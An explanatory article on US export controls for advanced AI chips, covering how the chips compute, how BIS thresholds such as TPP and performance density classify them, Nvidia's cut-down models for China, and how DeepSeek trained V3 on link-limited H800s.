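# Export controls on advanced AI chips, and what limits on use the chips already carry

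## What AI chips are and how export control works

Export controls are government rules on which goods may leave a country, who may receive them and for what purpose. The United States has applied such rules to AI chips, the processors that train and run systems like chatbots, since October 2022. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the goal is to limit how much computing power companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier AI, whether military or civilian. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, which are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR govern commercial products that also have military uses, known as "dual-use" goods.

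What such rules can achieve depends partly on how the chips work, and the chips spend most of their time on a single operation.

### One matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices, a computer pairs every row of the first with every column of the second. For each pairing, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, which gives one entry in the answer. For example, a row holding 2 and 3 and a column holding 4 and 5 give 2×4 + 3×5 = 23. An AI model consists largely of matrices whose entries, called weights, come from training. Running the model mostly means multiplying incoming data by these matrices.

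Suppose each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a plausible size for one layer of a language model. Their product has about 16.8 million entries, and each entry takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of roughly 137 billion operations. Each operation is simple, and no entry depends on any other, so a machine with enough arithmetic circuits can work on thousands of entries at once.

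The main processor in a laptop or phone has a small number of cores, each good at quickly running a long, varied list of instructions in which one step often depends on the last. An AI chip devotes far more of its silicon to arithmetic. The H100 NVL, a version of Nvidia's H100 data-center chip, has 132 processing blocks with four "tensor cores" each, or 528 in all, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026). A tensor core is a circuit that only multiplies small matrices. Together, the tensor cores can perform up to 835 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the example above would take about a sixth of a millisecond at full speed. A laptop processor that performed one trillion operations per second would take over 800 times as long.

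AI chips devote a larger share of their hardware to matrix work than the chips in consumer devices do. Most laptops and phones also contain a graphics processing unit (GPU), which draws images by doing many small calculations side by side, and newer ones often have a small matrix unit. Most AI chips descend from GPUs and are still called GPUs, although designers have increasingly adapted them to matrix work. On Nvidia's newer B200, each processing block has 256 kilobytes of memory that serves only the tensor cores, which are Nvidia's matrix units. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) recommends that programmers cut large multiplications into tiles of 64 by 64 numbers to make the best use of this memory.

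### Memory, links and firmware

AI chips keep the numbers they compute with in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. On the H100 NVL, this memory can deliver 3.9 trillion bytes per second. At two bytes per number, the three matrices in the example take up about 100 million bytes, which the memory can move in about 26 microseconds. The arithmetic takes about 165 microseconds, so it is what limits the chip's speed in this example.

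If the first matrix has only a single row, which is roughly the case when a chatbot writes a reply for one user, one word fragment at a time, the operations drop to about 34 million. The tensor cores could finish these in 0.04 microseconds, but fetching the whole second matrix from memory still takes nearly 9 microseconds, so they sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* puts the break-even point at about 214 operations per byte fetched, and the single row needs only about one. Serving many users together raises that figure, because each weight fetched is used for all of them. Two chips with the same arithmetic speed can therefore differ greatly in usefulness, depending on the job. The regulators' main measure of chip speed, total processing performance (TPP), counts only the arithmetic.

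Frontier training runs span hundreds or thousands of chips (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), which must keep exchanging partial results. Fast chip-to-chip links, which Nvidia calls NVLink, carry that traffic inside a group of chips. If these links are slow, the chips spend their time waiting for each other.

The remaining two parts are software. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages the chip, and the chip normally accepts it only if it carries the maker's digital signature. The driver is a program on the host computer that sends work to the chip. A chip's owner can choose which AI model to run on it but cannot easily replace signed firmware, so many proposals for controlling use start with the firmware. Signed firmware also underlies attestation, a cryptographic statement that lets someone at a distance verify the chip's identity and the state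 of its firmware.

### What an export license covers

The EAR allow anyone to carry out a transaction without a license unless a provision requires one, according to BIS's *Part 736*. BIS's *Part 732* lists five facts that determine whether a provision does: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

Suppose a distributor in Singapore wants to sell a server full of H100s to a data center in Malaysia. The distributor would first look up the server on the Commerce Control List, which gives each category of goods a code. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. Goods that are covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list, including most ordinary consumer products, are classified as EAR99.

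Next, the exporter checks the destination. For most listed goods, an X for that country in a chart means a license is required. For AI chips, the text of the regulations lists the destinations separately. The list includes the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China. On November 19, 2026, BIS added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion (unauthorized onward transfer). Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with US headquarters. So the distributor needs a license unless the Malaysian data center belongs to, for example, an American cloud company that qualifies.

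The recipient or the use can create a license requirement on its own. The EAR forbid anyone to knowingly send any item they cover, including EAR99 goods, to a prohibited end user or end use without a license. An exporter can therefore need a license for an ordinary graphics card because of what the customer plans to do with it. Such rules are called end-use controls. The last question, about what else the recipient does, concerns conduct such as financing or shipping goods for a weapons program.

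A BIS license covers only the transaction in the application. It usually names the approved items, the end users and intermediaries, the destinations, the quantities and a period of validity, according to the National Law Review, and it may add special conditions such as reporting duties. A buyer cannot rely on it to resell the server unless the applicant asked for resale, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The applicant must tell the other parties which conditions apply to them, and a false statement in the application voids the license from the day of issue, under BIS rules on issuing licenses. Some sales can instead go ahead under a license exception, a standing permission with its own conditions.

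The rules continue to apply after the first delivery. BIS's *What is a reexport?* defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as when a distributor in Singapore ships chips to another foreign country. BIS's *Part 734* adds the in-country transfer, a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. A sale can therefore require a license even if the server doesn't move. The rules also prohibit anyone from buying, storing, financing, servicing or using an item covered by the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it.

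Renting chips remotely long fell outside these controls because the chip stays where it is and only the customer's data moves. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS took the view that providing cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule keeps that position but narrows it.

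### Why US rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. A chip that goes from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia may never enter the United States. The EAR cover foreign goods when controlled US parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25 percent, but a bare chip has hardly any parts that could count toward that share.

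The foreign direct product rule closes the gap by basing control on how a manufacturer made the item. An early text of the rule, BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, defines a direct product as the "immediate product" of using a technology or software. The version for advanced computing has a product test and a destination test.

A chip meets the product test if it falls under 3A090 or a related entry and was made in one of two ways. Either it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as certain design tools, or it was made in a plant where a "major component" is itself the direct product of such technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing machines, so one such machine is enough. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American-designed tools at some stage, so US regulators can restrict chips made in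 Taiwan.

BIS has widened the destination test. At first it covered only items bound for China or Macau. By November 2024 BIS had extended it to three broad groups of countries, with exemptions for many allies, and to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, wherever they operated. The current text covers chips "destined to any location worldwide." The November 2026 rule kept that worldwide scope when it repealed most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide chip licensing that the government never enforced.

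BIS warns that an item can be subject to the EAR, which apply worldwide, without needing a license. For example, a Taiwanese-made H100 on its way to a German company falls under US rules, but the sale would ordinarily need no license. This broad scope lets BIS later add a license requirement for a country or a use without first having to establish that the rules apply to the chip.

Foreign companies have reason to comply because BIS can impose civil penalties on violators and cut them off from US exports. Losing access to those exports is probably the greater threat to a factory full of American equipment. This leverage depends on advanced chips being made in only a few places. TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated advanced manufacturing as of 2023, and Ansari argues that the controls would lose force if production spread.

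### Five kinds of restriction

The licensing system regulates only people and companies. It depends on someone being able to check after the sale who is using a chip and for what, and to notice if the chip moves on through a third country. Ansari observes that the controls themselves provide neither ability. Ansari sorts 20 governance mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and classifies export controls as a "hardware-level enforcement mechanism." That label is misleading, because the hardware does not enforce the export rules.

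It is more useful to classify restrictions by where they sit and what happens when someone ignores them. This gives five kinds, and ordinary vehicles have an example of each.

| Kind of restriction | Everyday example | What happens if the user ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance cap | A moped with a small engine | The user cannot ignore it: the moped is slow on every road |
| Legal condition | A driver's license that requires glasses | The car runs, and the driver risks a fine |
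| Contract term | A rental agreement that forbids taking the car abroad | The car crosses the border, and the rental company can claim damages |
| Reporting function | A tracking device in the rental car | The company sees where the car is, and the car keeps going |
| Technical use restriction | A breath-test lock on the ignition | The engine does not start |

People most often confuse the performance cap with the technical use restriction because both are built into the product. A cap permanently slows every job equally, whether it is a weather forecast or a chatbot. A technical use restriction leaves the chip at full speed for permitted work and blocks or degrades the rest. A similar commercial system, Intel On Demand, which Ansari mentions as a precedent, keeps certain features of a processor locked until the customer pays for them.

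These kinds of limits can also be combined. A legal condition can require a tracker, and a lock can rely on a tracker. Under one proposal, known as region locking, a chip would lose functions if nobody could verify its location. BIS also treats a software key that lets someone use a piece of hardware like the hardware itself, so sending the key abroad requires the same authorization. Keys that only unlock dormant features are exempt. The rule has an effect only if the maker has built a chip that needs a key.

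When a technician in a foreign data center powers on a new server, the export license and the sales contract are documents on file. The firmware loads, the driver starts and the chip begins to multiply matrices. Which of the five restrictions is operating at that point?

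## How the rules decide which chips are controlled

Whether that server needed an export license depended on two numbers that anyone can work out from the chip's datasheet. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast the chip does arithmetic. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area. Both come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that rewrote entry 3A090 of the control list.

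### Working out TPP and density

The formula for TPP is:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of these steps. The formula contains a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed printed on the datasheet. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

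The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. An AI chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length makes the two speeds comparable. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a TPP of 4,992. Where the formats give different results, the highest one counts, so BIS rates the H100 by the kind of arithmetic that AI uses. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 15,800. At 64 bits, the precision that many scientific simulations need, it performs only 67 trillion, which would give a TPP of less than 4,300.

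TPP counts only a chip's speed on ordinary, "dense" matrices. Datasheets often advertise twice that speed by assuming that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern, which the chip can skip. The exporter uses the highest dense figure that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so TPP is a claimed maximum rather than a measurement. Since January 2026, however, BIS has required an independent US laboratory to confirm the specifications of some chips bound for China.

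**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters**

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies with "non-planar" transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon and are used in all leading manufacturing processes. A maker therefore cannot lower a chip's density by packaging it with a large, cheap die made in an older process that uses flat transistors.

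A chip falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b if it meets any one row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Under the 2023 rule, a seller needed a license to ship a data-center chip in paragraph 3A090.a to China, which BIS would presumably refuse. The seller could ship a data-center chip in 3A090.b there without a license if it first notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days.

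BIS added a density threshold because buyers could otherwise get around a limit on speed by purchasing a larger number of smaller chips. The threshold of 5.92 is the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of about 811 square millimeters, close to the A100's 826. It therefore covers chips with about the same computing density as an A100, even if they are much smaller.

If Nvidia cut the A100 design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, below 4,800. Their density would still be about 6.0, so all three would fall under 3A090.a. Four equal chips would have a TPP of 1,248 each and would escape control, because no density threshold applies below 1,600. An H100 would have to be cut into ten chips to escape. The density test makes this workaround more expensive but doesn't rule it out. The added expense comes from having to house, power and connect many more chips.

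### Six chips measured

The speeds and memory bandwidths below come from Nvidia's and AMD's datasheets, and the speeds are for dense 8-bit operations. The die areas for the MI325X and the B200, which each combine several dies, are estimates. The H100 is the SXM version, which is somewhat faster than the H100 NVL, whose TPP is about 13,400.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Paragraph |
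| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Neither |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,919 | about 2,400 | about 9 | 6,000 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 8,000 | 3A090.a |

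Some of these chips are very close to a threshold. The A100 exceeds the 4,800 threshold by 4 percent. The H20, which Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, falls 32 points short of the 2,400 at which 3A090.b would have covered it. The MI325X comes within half a percent of 21,000, a limit that BIS introduced in January 2026. A chip can end up this close because regulators set the threshold with an existing product in mind, or because the manufacturer designed the chip to stay under it.

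### When were these controls introduced?

BIS published the first general controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022, six weeks after the government had restricted Nvidia's top chips by letter.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| August 26, 2022 | The US government informs Nvidia that it needs a license to sell the A100 and H100 to China and Russia |
| October 7, 2022 | BIS issues the first public rule, which creates 3A090 and 4A090 |
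| October 17, 2023 | BIS announces the current thresholds for TPP and density, in effect from November 17 |
| April 4, 2024 | BIS publishes a follow-up to the October 2023 rules |
| December 5, 2024 | BIS publishes a further rule on China's advanced computing and chipmaking |
| January 15, 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing |
| January 16, 2025 | BIS publishes a due-diligence rule for chip factories |
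| May 15, 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the worldwide license requirement |
| January 15, 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review for China of chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s |
| November 19, 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The letters of August 2022 used a power to require an individual company to get a license for a particular product. Nvidia disclosed its letter in a filing to US securities regulators on August 31. The requirement covered the A100, the coming H100, and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip bandwidth. AMD also received new requirements. Such letters take effect quickly, but they bind only the companies that receive them, and other sellers cannot look them up.

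BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) replaced the letters with a public standard, which took effect in stages on October 7, 12 and 21. BIS skipped the usual grace period. It later argued that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to stockpile parts for supercomputers.

The 2022 standard controlled chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed multiplied by the bit length had to reach 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made technical sense because large training runs depend heavily on fast links. But a maker could escape the controls by lowering either figure. Nvidia lowered the link speed and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800.

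Exporters also had trouble with the calculation because BIS had not defined "operations" and the industry had no consistent definition. After consulting its technical advisory committee, BIS considered publishing a practical guide to the calculation but decided to rewrite the entry instead.

The rewrite came a year later. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), a law firm's summary, dates the announcement to October 17, 2023. BIS had concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability." It dropped the bandwidth condition and, as BIS explained in its own summary, restricted chips that exceeded *either* a speed threshold or a density threshold. That closed the earlier escape route, because a maker now had to stay below both. (One reply to a commenter in the 2023 rule states that BIS kept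 the bandwidth criterion, but the new text of 3A090 contains none.)

BIS made two other changes in the same rule. Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so BIS extended the license requirement beyond China and Macau to many more countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. It also changed how the rules cover products classified elsewhere on the control list, such as a server with certain encryption functions, which may belong under an encryption entry rather than 4A090. The 2022 rule had covered these products with a catch-all phrase, which exporters called burdensome and possibly unworkable. BIS replaced the phrase with a ".z" paragraph in each of nine entries, for items that match the performance in 3A090 or 4A090.

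BIS then made smaller changes in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) and in the rule it published that December. The entry now has a third paragraph, 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

All these tests apply to one chip at a time. A country outside the list could buy any number of H100s, and Chinese companies could try to obtain or use them there. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to control quantities. BIS described the rule's target as the worldwide spread of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips.

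The rule required a license for 3A090.a chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could import the chips almost freely. China and other arms-embargoed countries remained largely barred from buying them. Most other countries each received an allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count against the allocation. The rule also created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

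TPP had been used to limit the speed of individual chips, but these allocations also made it a unit in which governments could ration computing power. That use continued after the rule ended. Under the January 2026 rule, the total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed half the total shipped to US customers. The license requirement for rented computing power, introduced in November 2026, starts above 12 million TPP, which is about 758 H100s, 333 B200s or 2,404 A100s.

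The chip industry and US partners and allies protested the Diffusion Rule. According to Covington (2026), the administration announced on May 15, 2025 that it would no longer enforce the worldwide requirement, but it continued to require licenses for the countries listed in 2023 and for companies headquartered in China. The worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations for the next 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that companies were also unsure about parts of the rule that only codified older BIS guidance. The November 2026 repeal removed the entry for model weights and several license exceptions but kept an exception for chip manufacturing.

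### The upper limits of January 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China. BIS carried this out five weeks later in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule did not change the thresholds in 3A090, so an H200 bound for China still needs a license. But BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided the chips ship from the United States and the applicant meets a list of conditions.

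Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its working memory, including high-bandwidth memory. A chip has to stay below both limits to be eligible for case-by-case review for export to China. The A100, H100, H200 and MI325X qualify, and BIS names the last two as examples. The B200 exceeds both limits and faces a presumption of denial. The H20 falls outside both groups because it is below the 3A090 thresholds.

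### Gaming cards and data-center cards

Graphics cards for gaming do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, and the faster ones would meet the thresholds. BIS therefore added an exclusion to entry 3A090 in 2023 for any chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. BIS wanted to keep the entry from covering more and more consumer products as they improved.

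Nvidia's L4 and GeForce RTX 4070 Ti show how much depends on this criterion. Both use the same die design, with an area of about 295 square millimeters. The L4, a low-power card for data centers, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6 by Nvidia's published speeds, which puts it in 3A090.a. The RTX 4070 Ti is faster and denser, with a TPP of about 2,560 and a density of 8.7, but it falls outside 3A090 because Nvidia sells it as a gaming card.

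The exclusion ends at a TPP of 4,800. The RTX 4090, the top gaming card of the same generation, reaches about 5,300 and falls under 3A090.a. The 2023 rule offered the same notification procedure for such cards as for the slower data-center chips in 3A090.b. A fixed limit covers more consumer products with each generation, which BIS had hoped to avoid. In 2023, it asked the public how to refine the criteria.

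Chips that fall outside 3A090 usually remain on the control list. A looser entry, 3A991.p, covers chips that perform 8 trillion operations per second or more, which includes every card mentioned here. BIS controls chips under that entry for antiterrorism reasons only, although the rules on prohibited users and uses still apply.

The "designed or marketed" criterion is unusual because it depends on the maker's intentions and advertising rather than the chip's physical properties. It does not prevent a buyer from filling a server with gaming cards. It also creates a problem for contract factories such as TSMC, which know the size of the die and the process they used but largely depend on the customer to tell them how fast the finished chip will be and who will buy it.

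BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this by requiring factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a and are meant for data centers, unless they can show otherwise by one of several approved routes. In November 2026 BIS narrowed those routes for chips from designers it has not approved or authorized.

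### What the numbers leave out

Neither TPP nor density reflects memory speed. The H100 and the H200 have identical figures for both, but the H200 can read its memory 43 percent faster.

The two multiplications from the previous section show how much this can matter. At full speed, an H100 would multiply the two large matrices in about 139 microseconds, while an H20, which has about one-seventh of the TPP, would need about 929. The single-row multiplication, which memory limits, would take about 10.0 microseconds on the controlled H100 and 8.4 on the uncontrolled H20, so the H20 would be faster. The memory limit of January 2026 partly corrects for this, but it applies only to the review of license applications, and the thresholds in 3A090.a and 3A090.b still ignore memory.

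The entry also doesn't depend on how many chips a buyer has. BIS covers large installations through a separate rule on supercomputers, which it defines as systems that can perform at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200,000 trillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit figure. That rule depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans. BIS expects exporters to evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business, but not to collect a statement from every computer user in China.

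Neither TPP nor density depends on what a chip will be used for. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 whether it forecasts the weather or simulates a warhead. Yet BIS justifies the controls almost entirely by use, citing the design of weapons of mass destruction, military planning, and surveillance. In the 2023 rule, BIS attributed this mismatch to China's policy of "military-civil fusion," which directs civilian technology toward the armed forces and so makes it hard for officials and exporters to identify sales that will serve only civilian purposes. BIS can read a chip's capacity off its datasheet, so it uses capacity as a stand-in for use. A Chinese hospital that wants an H100 to analyze scans therefore needs a license, just as a weapons laboratory does.

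## Chips cut down to fit the rules

Nvidia has responded to each round of thresholds by making slower chips for China. It takes an existing design, lowers whichever figure the rules limit until the chip falls below the threshold, and sells the result without needing a license. This performance cap is the only restriction that the export rules have clearly led a manufacturer to build into its chips.

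| Chip for China | Based on | What Nvidia cut | From | To | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A800 | A100 | Link bandwidth | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s (2022) |
| H800 | H100 | Link bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s (2022) |
| H20 | H100 | TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 2,400 (2023) |
| RTX 4090 D | RTX 4090 | TPP | about 5,300 | about 4,700 | 4,800 (2023) |
| RTX 5090 D | RTX 5090 | TPP | about 6,700 | 4,750 | 4,800 (2023) |

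### What Nvidia cut

Nvidia made the A800 comply with the 2022 standard by slowing its links to other chips. According to eeNews Europe, a specification posted by the Chinese distributor Omnisky listed the A800's link bandwidth as 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* noted that the other key figures were the same or nearly so.

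Nvidia took the same approach with the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that Nvidia reduced the link bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second "for regulatory compliance." Nvidia also cut the chip's 64-bit arithmetic from 67 trillion operations per second to about one trillion, according to its datasheets. That cut made no difference under 3A090, which uses a chip's highest figure, so it was probably a response to the supercomputer rule. About 1,500 H100s reach that rule's 64-bit limit, compared with about 100,000 H800s, though far fewer H800s would reach its 32-bit limit.

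The October 2023 rule soon covered the A800 and H800, because it dropped the bandwidth condition and both chips had kept nearly all the arithmetic speed of the chips they were based on. The new restrictions were due to start on November 17, but the government told Nvidia that they applied to its chips immediately, according to Fortune (2023).

Nvidia therefore had to cut the H20's arithmetic performance. It lowered the TPP by 85 percent from the H100's but kept the full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, because the rules no longer counted link speed. The H20 also had to stay below a performance density of 3.2. Its large die helped, because density is based on the whole die, including circuits that Nvidia has switched off. The same TPP on a die smaller than 740 square millimeters would have put the chip in 3A090.b. Two smaller data-center chips for China came about as close to the limits.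 The L20 has a density of about 3.1, and the L2 has a TPP of about 1,540, just under the 1,600 threshold below which density doesn't matter.

The RTX 4090 exceeded the TPP limit for gaming cards by about 10 percent, so Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D with 114 processing blocks instead of 128. For the RTX 5090 D, it kept all the blocks and slowed only the matrix arithmetic, which most games depend on much less. The later RTX 5090 D V2 also has its memory bandwidth cut from 1,792 to 1,344 gigabytes per second. Entry 3A090 doesn't limit a gaming card's memory bandwidth, but in April 2025 Intel reportedly told Chinese customers that chips with 1,400 gigabytes per second or more would need a license. Nvidia may have been designing for the same limit.

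### How a reduction becomes permanent

When the A800 appeared, Nvidia said the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it" (Euronews, 2022). The wording follows the 2022 export-control entry, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. The entry would still have covered the A800 if customers could lift its limit with new software.

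Nvidia did not explain in its statement what makes the limit permanent. HotHardware guessed that it was something like "LHR," a limiter that Nvidia had put on gaming cards to slow cryptocurrency mining. But LHR was designed to detect a particular kind of program, and lowering a link's speed doesn't require that. Chipmakers have simpler methods, which they use on almost every large chip they sell.

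The usual way to cut down a chip is to switch off parts of it. Large dies often contain defects, so manufacturers include spare units in the design, then disable the faulty ones and enough good ones that every chip of a model has the same number active. The H100's design has 144 processing blocks, for example, and the SXM version ships with 132 of them active. Nvidia calls this "floorsweeping." It also lets a company make several products from one design.

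The factory typically records which units are disabled in fuses, tiny elements on the die that it can alter electrically only once and that software cannot reset. The chip reads them each time it starts. Other limits, such as maximum clock speed and power draw, are often set in firmware, so they are only as secure as the firmware. In 2010, buyers of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 found that they could load the firmware of the more expensive HD 6970 and turn on processing units that AMD had disabled. A chip that accepts only firmware signed by its maker prevents this, unless someone steals the signing key or finds a flaw in the signature check.

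The link speeds of the A800 and H800 suggest that Nvidia switched off some of their NVLink connections. Each connection carries 50 gigabytes per second, and the A100 has 12 of them and the H100 has 18. The A800 and H800 each have a total link speed of 400 gigabytes per second, which is exactly what eight connections would provide.

The H20 has 78 active blocks, or 59 percent of the H100's 132, but only 15 percent of the H100's matrix speed, so each block must do matrix arithmetic at about a quarter of the normal rate. Nvidia could have done this by disabling part of each tensor core with fuses, or by having firmware limit how often the cores receive work. Its published specifications don't include the method. The method would matter to anyone trying to undo the cap, because only blowing fuses physically changes the chip.

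### Training DeepSeek-V3 on H800s

The best public evidence on what the link cap achieved comes from DeepSeek. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In the company's own tests, V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of late 2024.

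The large matrix multiplication from the first section shows how slow links can delay computation. An H100 or H800 finishes it in about 139 microseconds and produces a result of about 34 million bytes. An H100 can send that result to a neighboring chip in about 75 microseconds, since half of its 900 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth runs in each direction. It can compute the next result at the same time. An H800 needs 168 microseconds to send the result, which is longer than the multiplication takes, so its tensor cores would have to wait.

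This problem is worst in tensor parallelism, where several chips share every multiplication and swap partial results at each layer. Zhao and colleagues avoided this method in training because NVLink bandwidth was limited. They instead gave whole layers to different groups of chips, which requires much less traffic between them.

V3's design as a "mixture of experts" also created traffic. Such a model uses only some of its weights for each token (a word or word fragment). Most of V3's layers contain 256 blocks of weights, called experts, and the model sends each token to eight of them. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel between servers and back. If DeepSeek had done nothing about this traffic, it would have taken about as long as the computing.

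DeepSeek reduced the delay in several ways:

- It limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses the slower network between servers once per server, and NVLink then passes it on to the right chips inside. This at least halves the traffic for a token whose experts would otherwise have been in all eight servers.
- It wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets chips compute on one batch of data while sending another. The price is keeping two copies of the model's parameters.
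- It sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved that part of the traffic.
- It set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication.

That last measure took 15 percent of each chip's blocks away from computing. The export rules were not the only reason for this loss. Much of this engineering dealt with the network between servers, which offered each chip only 50 gigabytes per second in each direction. H100 servers with the same network cards would have had the same bottleneck. Avoiding tensor parallelism is the clearest response to the cap itself.

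A rough calculation also suggests that the cap on link speed slowed training only slightly. Zhao and colleagues put the training work at about 250 billion operations per token. V3's main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 386 trillion operations per second, or 39 percent of its 16-bit peak. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on H100s with full-speed links. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because DeepSeek did most of its multiplications at 8 bits, where the chip's peak is twice as high. But V3 is a mixture of experts, which is harder to run efficiently than Meta's model. The H800 was still well over half as useful as an H100, even though its links were less than half as fast.

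The number of chips may have been a tighter limit. DeepSeek's network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000, "due to policy and regulatory constraints." Zhao and colleagues do not specify which constraints.

Cutting a chip's arithmetic speed limits training much more. DeepSeek achieved 386 trillion operations per second on each H800, which is more than an H20's theoretical peak. At the same share of peak speed, 2,048 H20s would have needed almost a year for the training run that took the H800s 54 days.

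### Why the H20 is good at running models

Nvidia gave the H20 more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes instead of 80) and about 19 percent more memory bandwidth. Memory and bandwidth matter most when a model generates text.

To write each new token, a model reads stored data about every earlier token in the conversation. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, this store (the "KV cache") grows by 516 kilobytes per token, according to Zhao and colleagues. After 100,000 tokens, the hardware has to read about 52 gigabytes to produce the next one, which would take about 13 milliseconds at the H20's memory speed and 15 at the H100's. Serving many users together does not reduce the amount read per conversation, because each conversation has its own cache.

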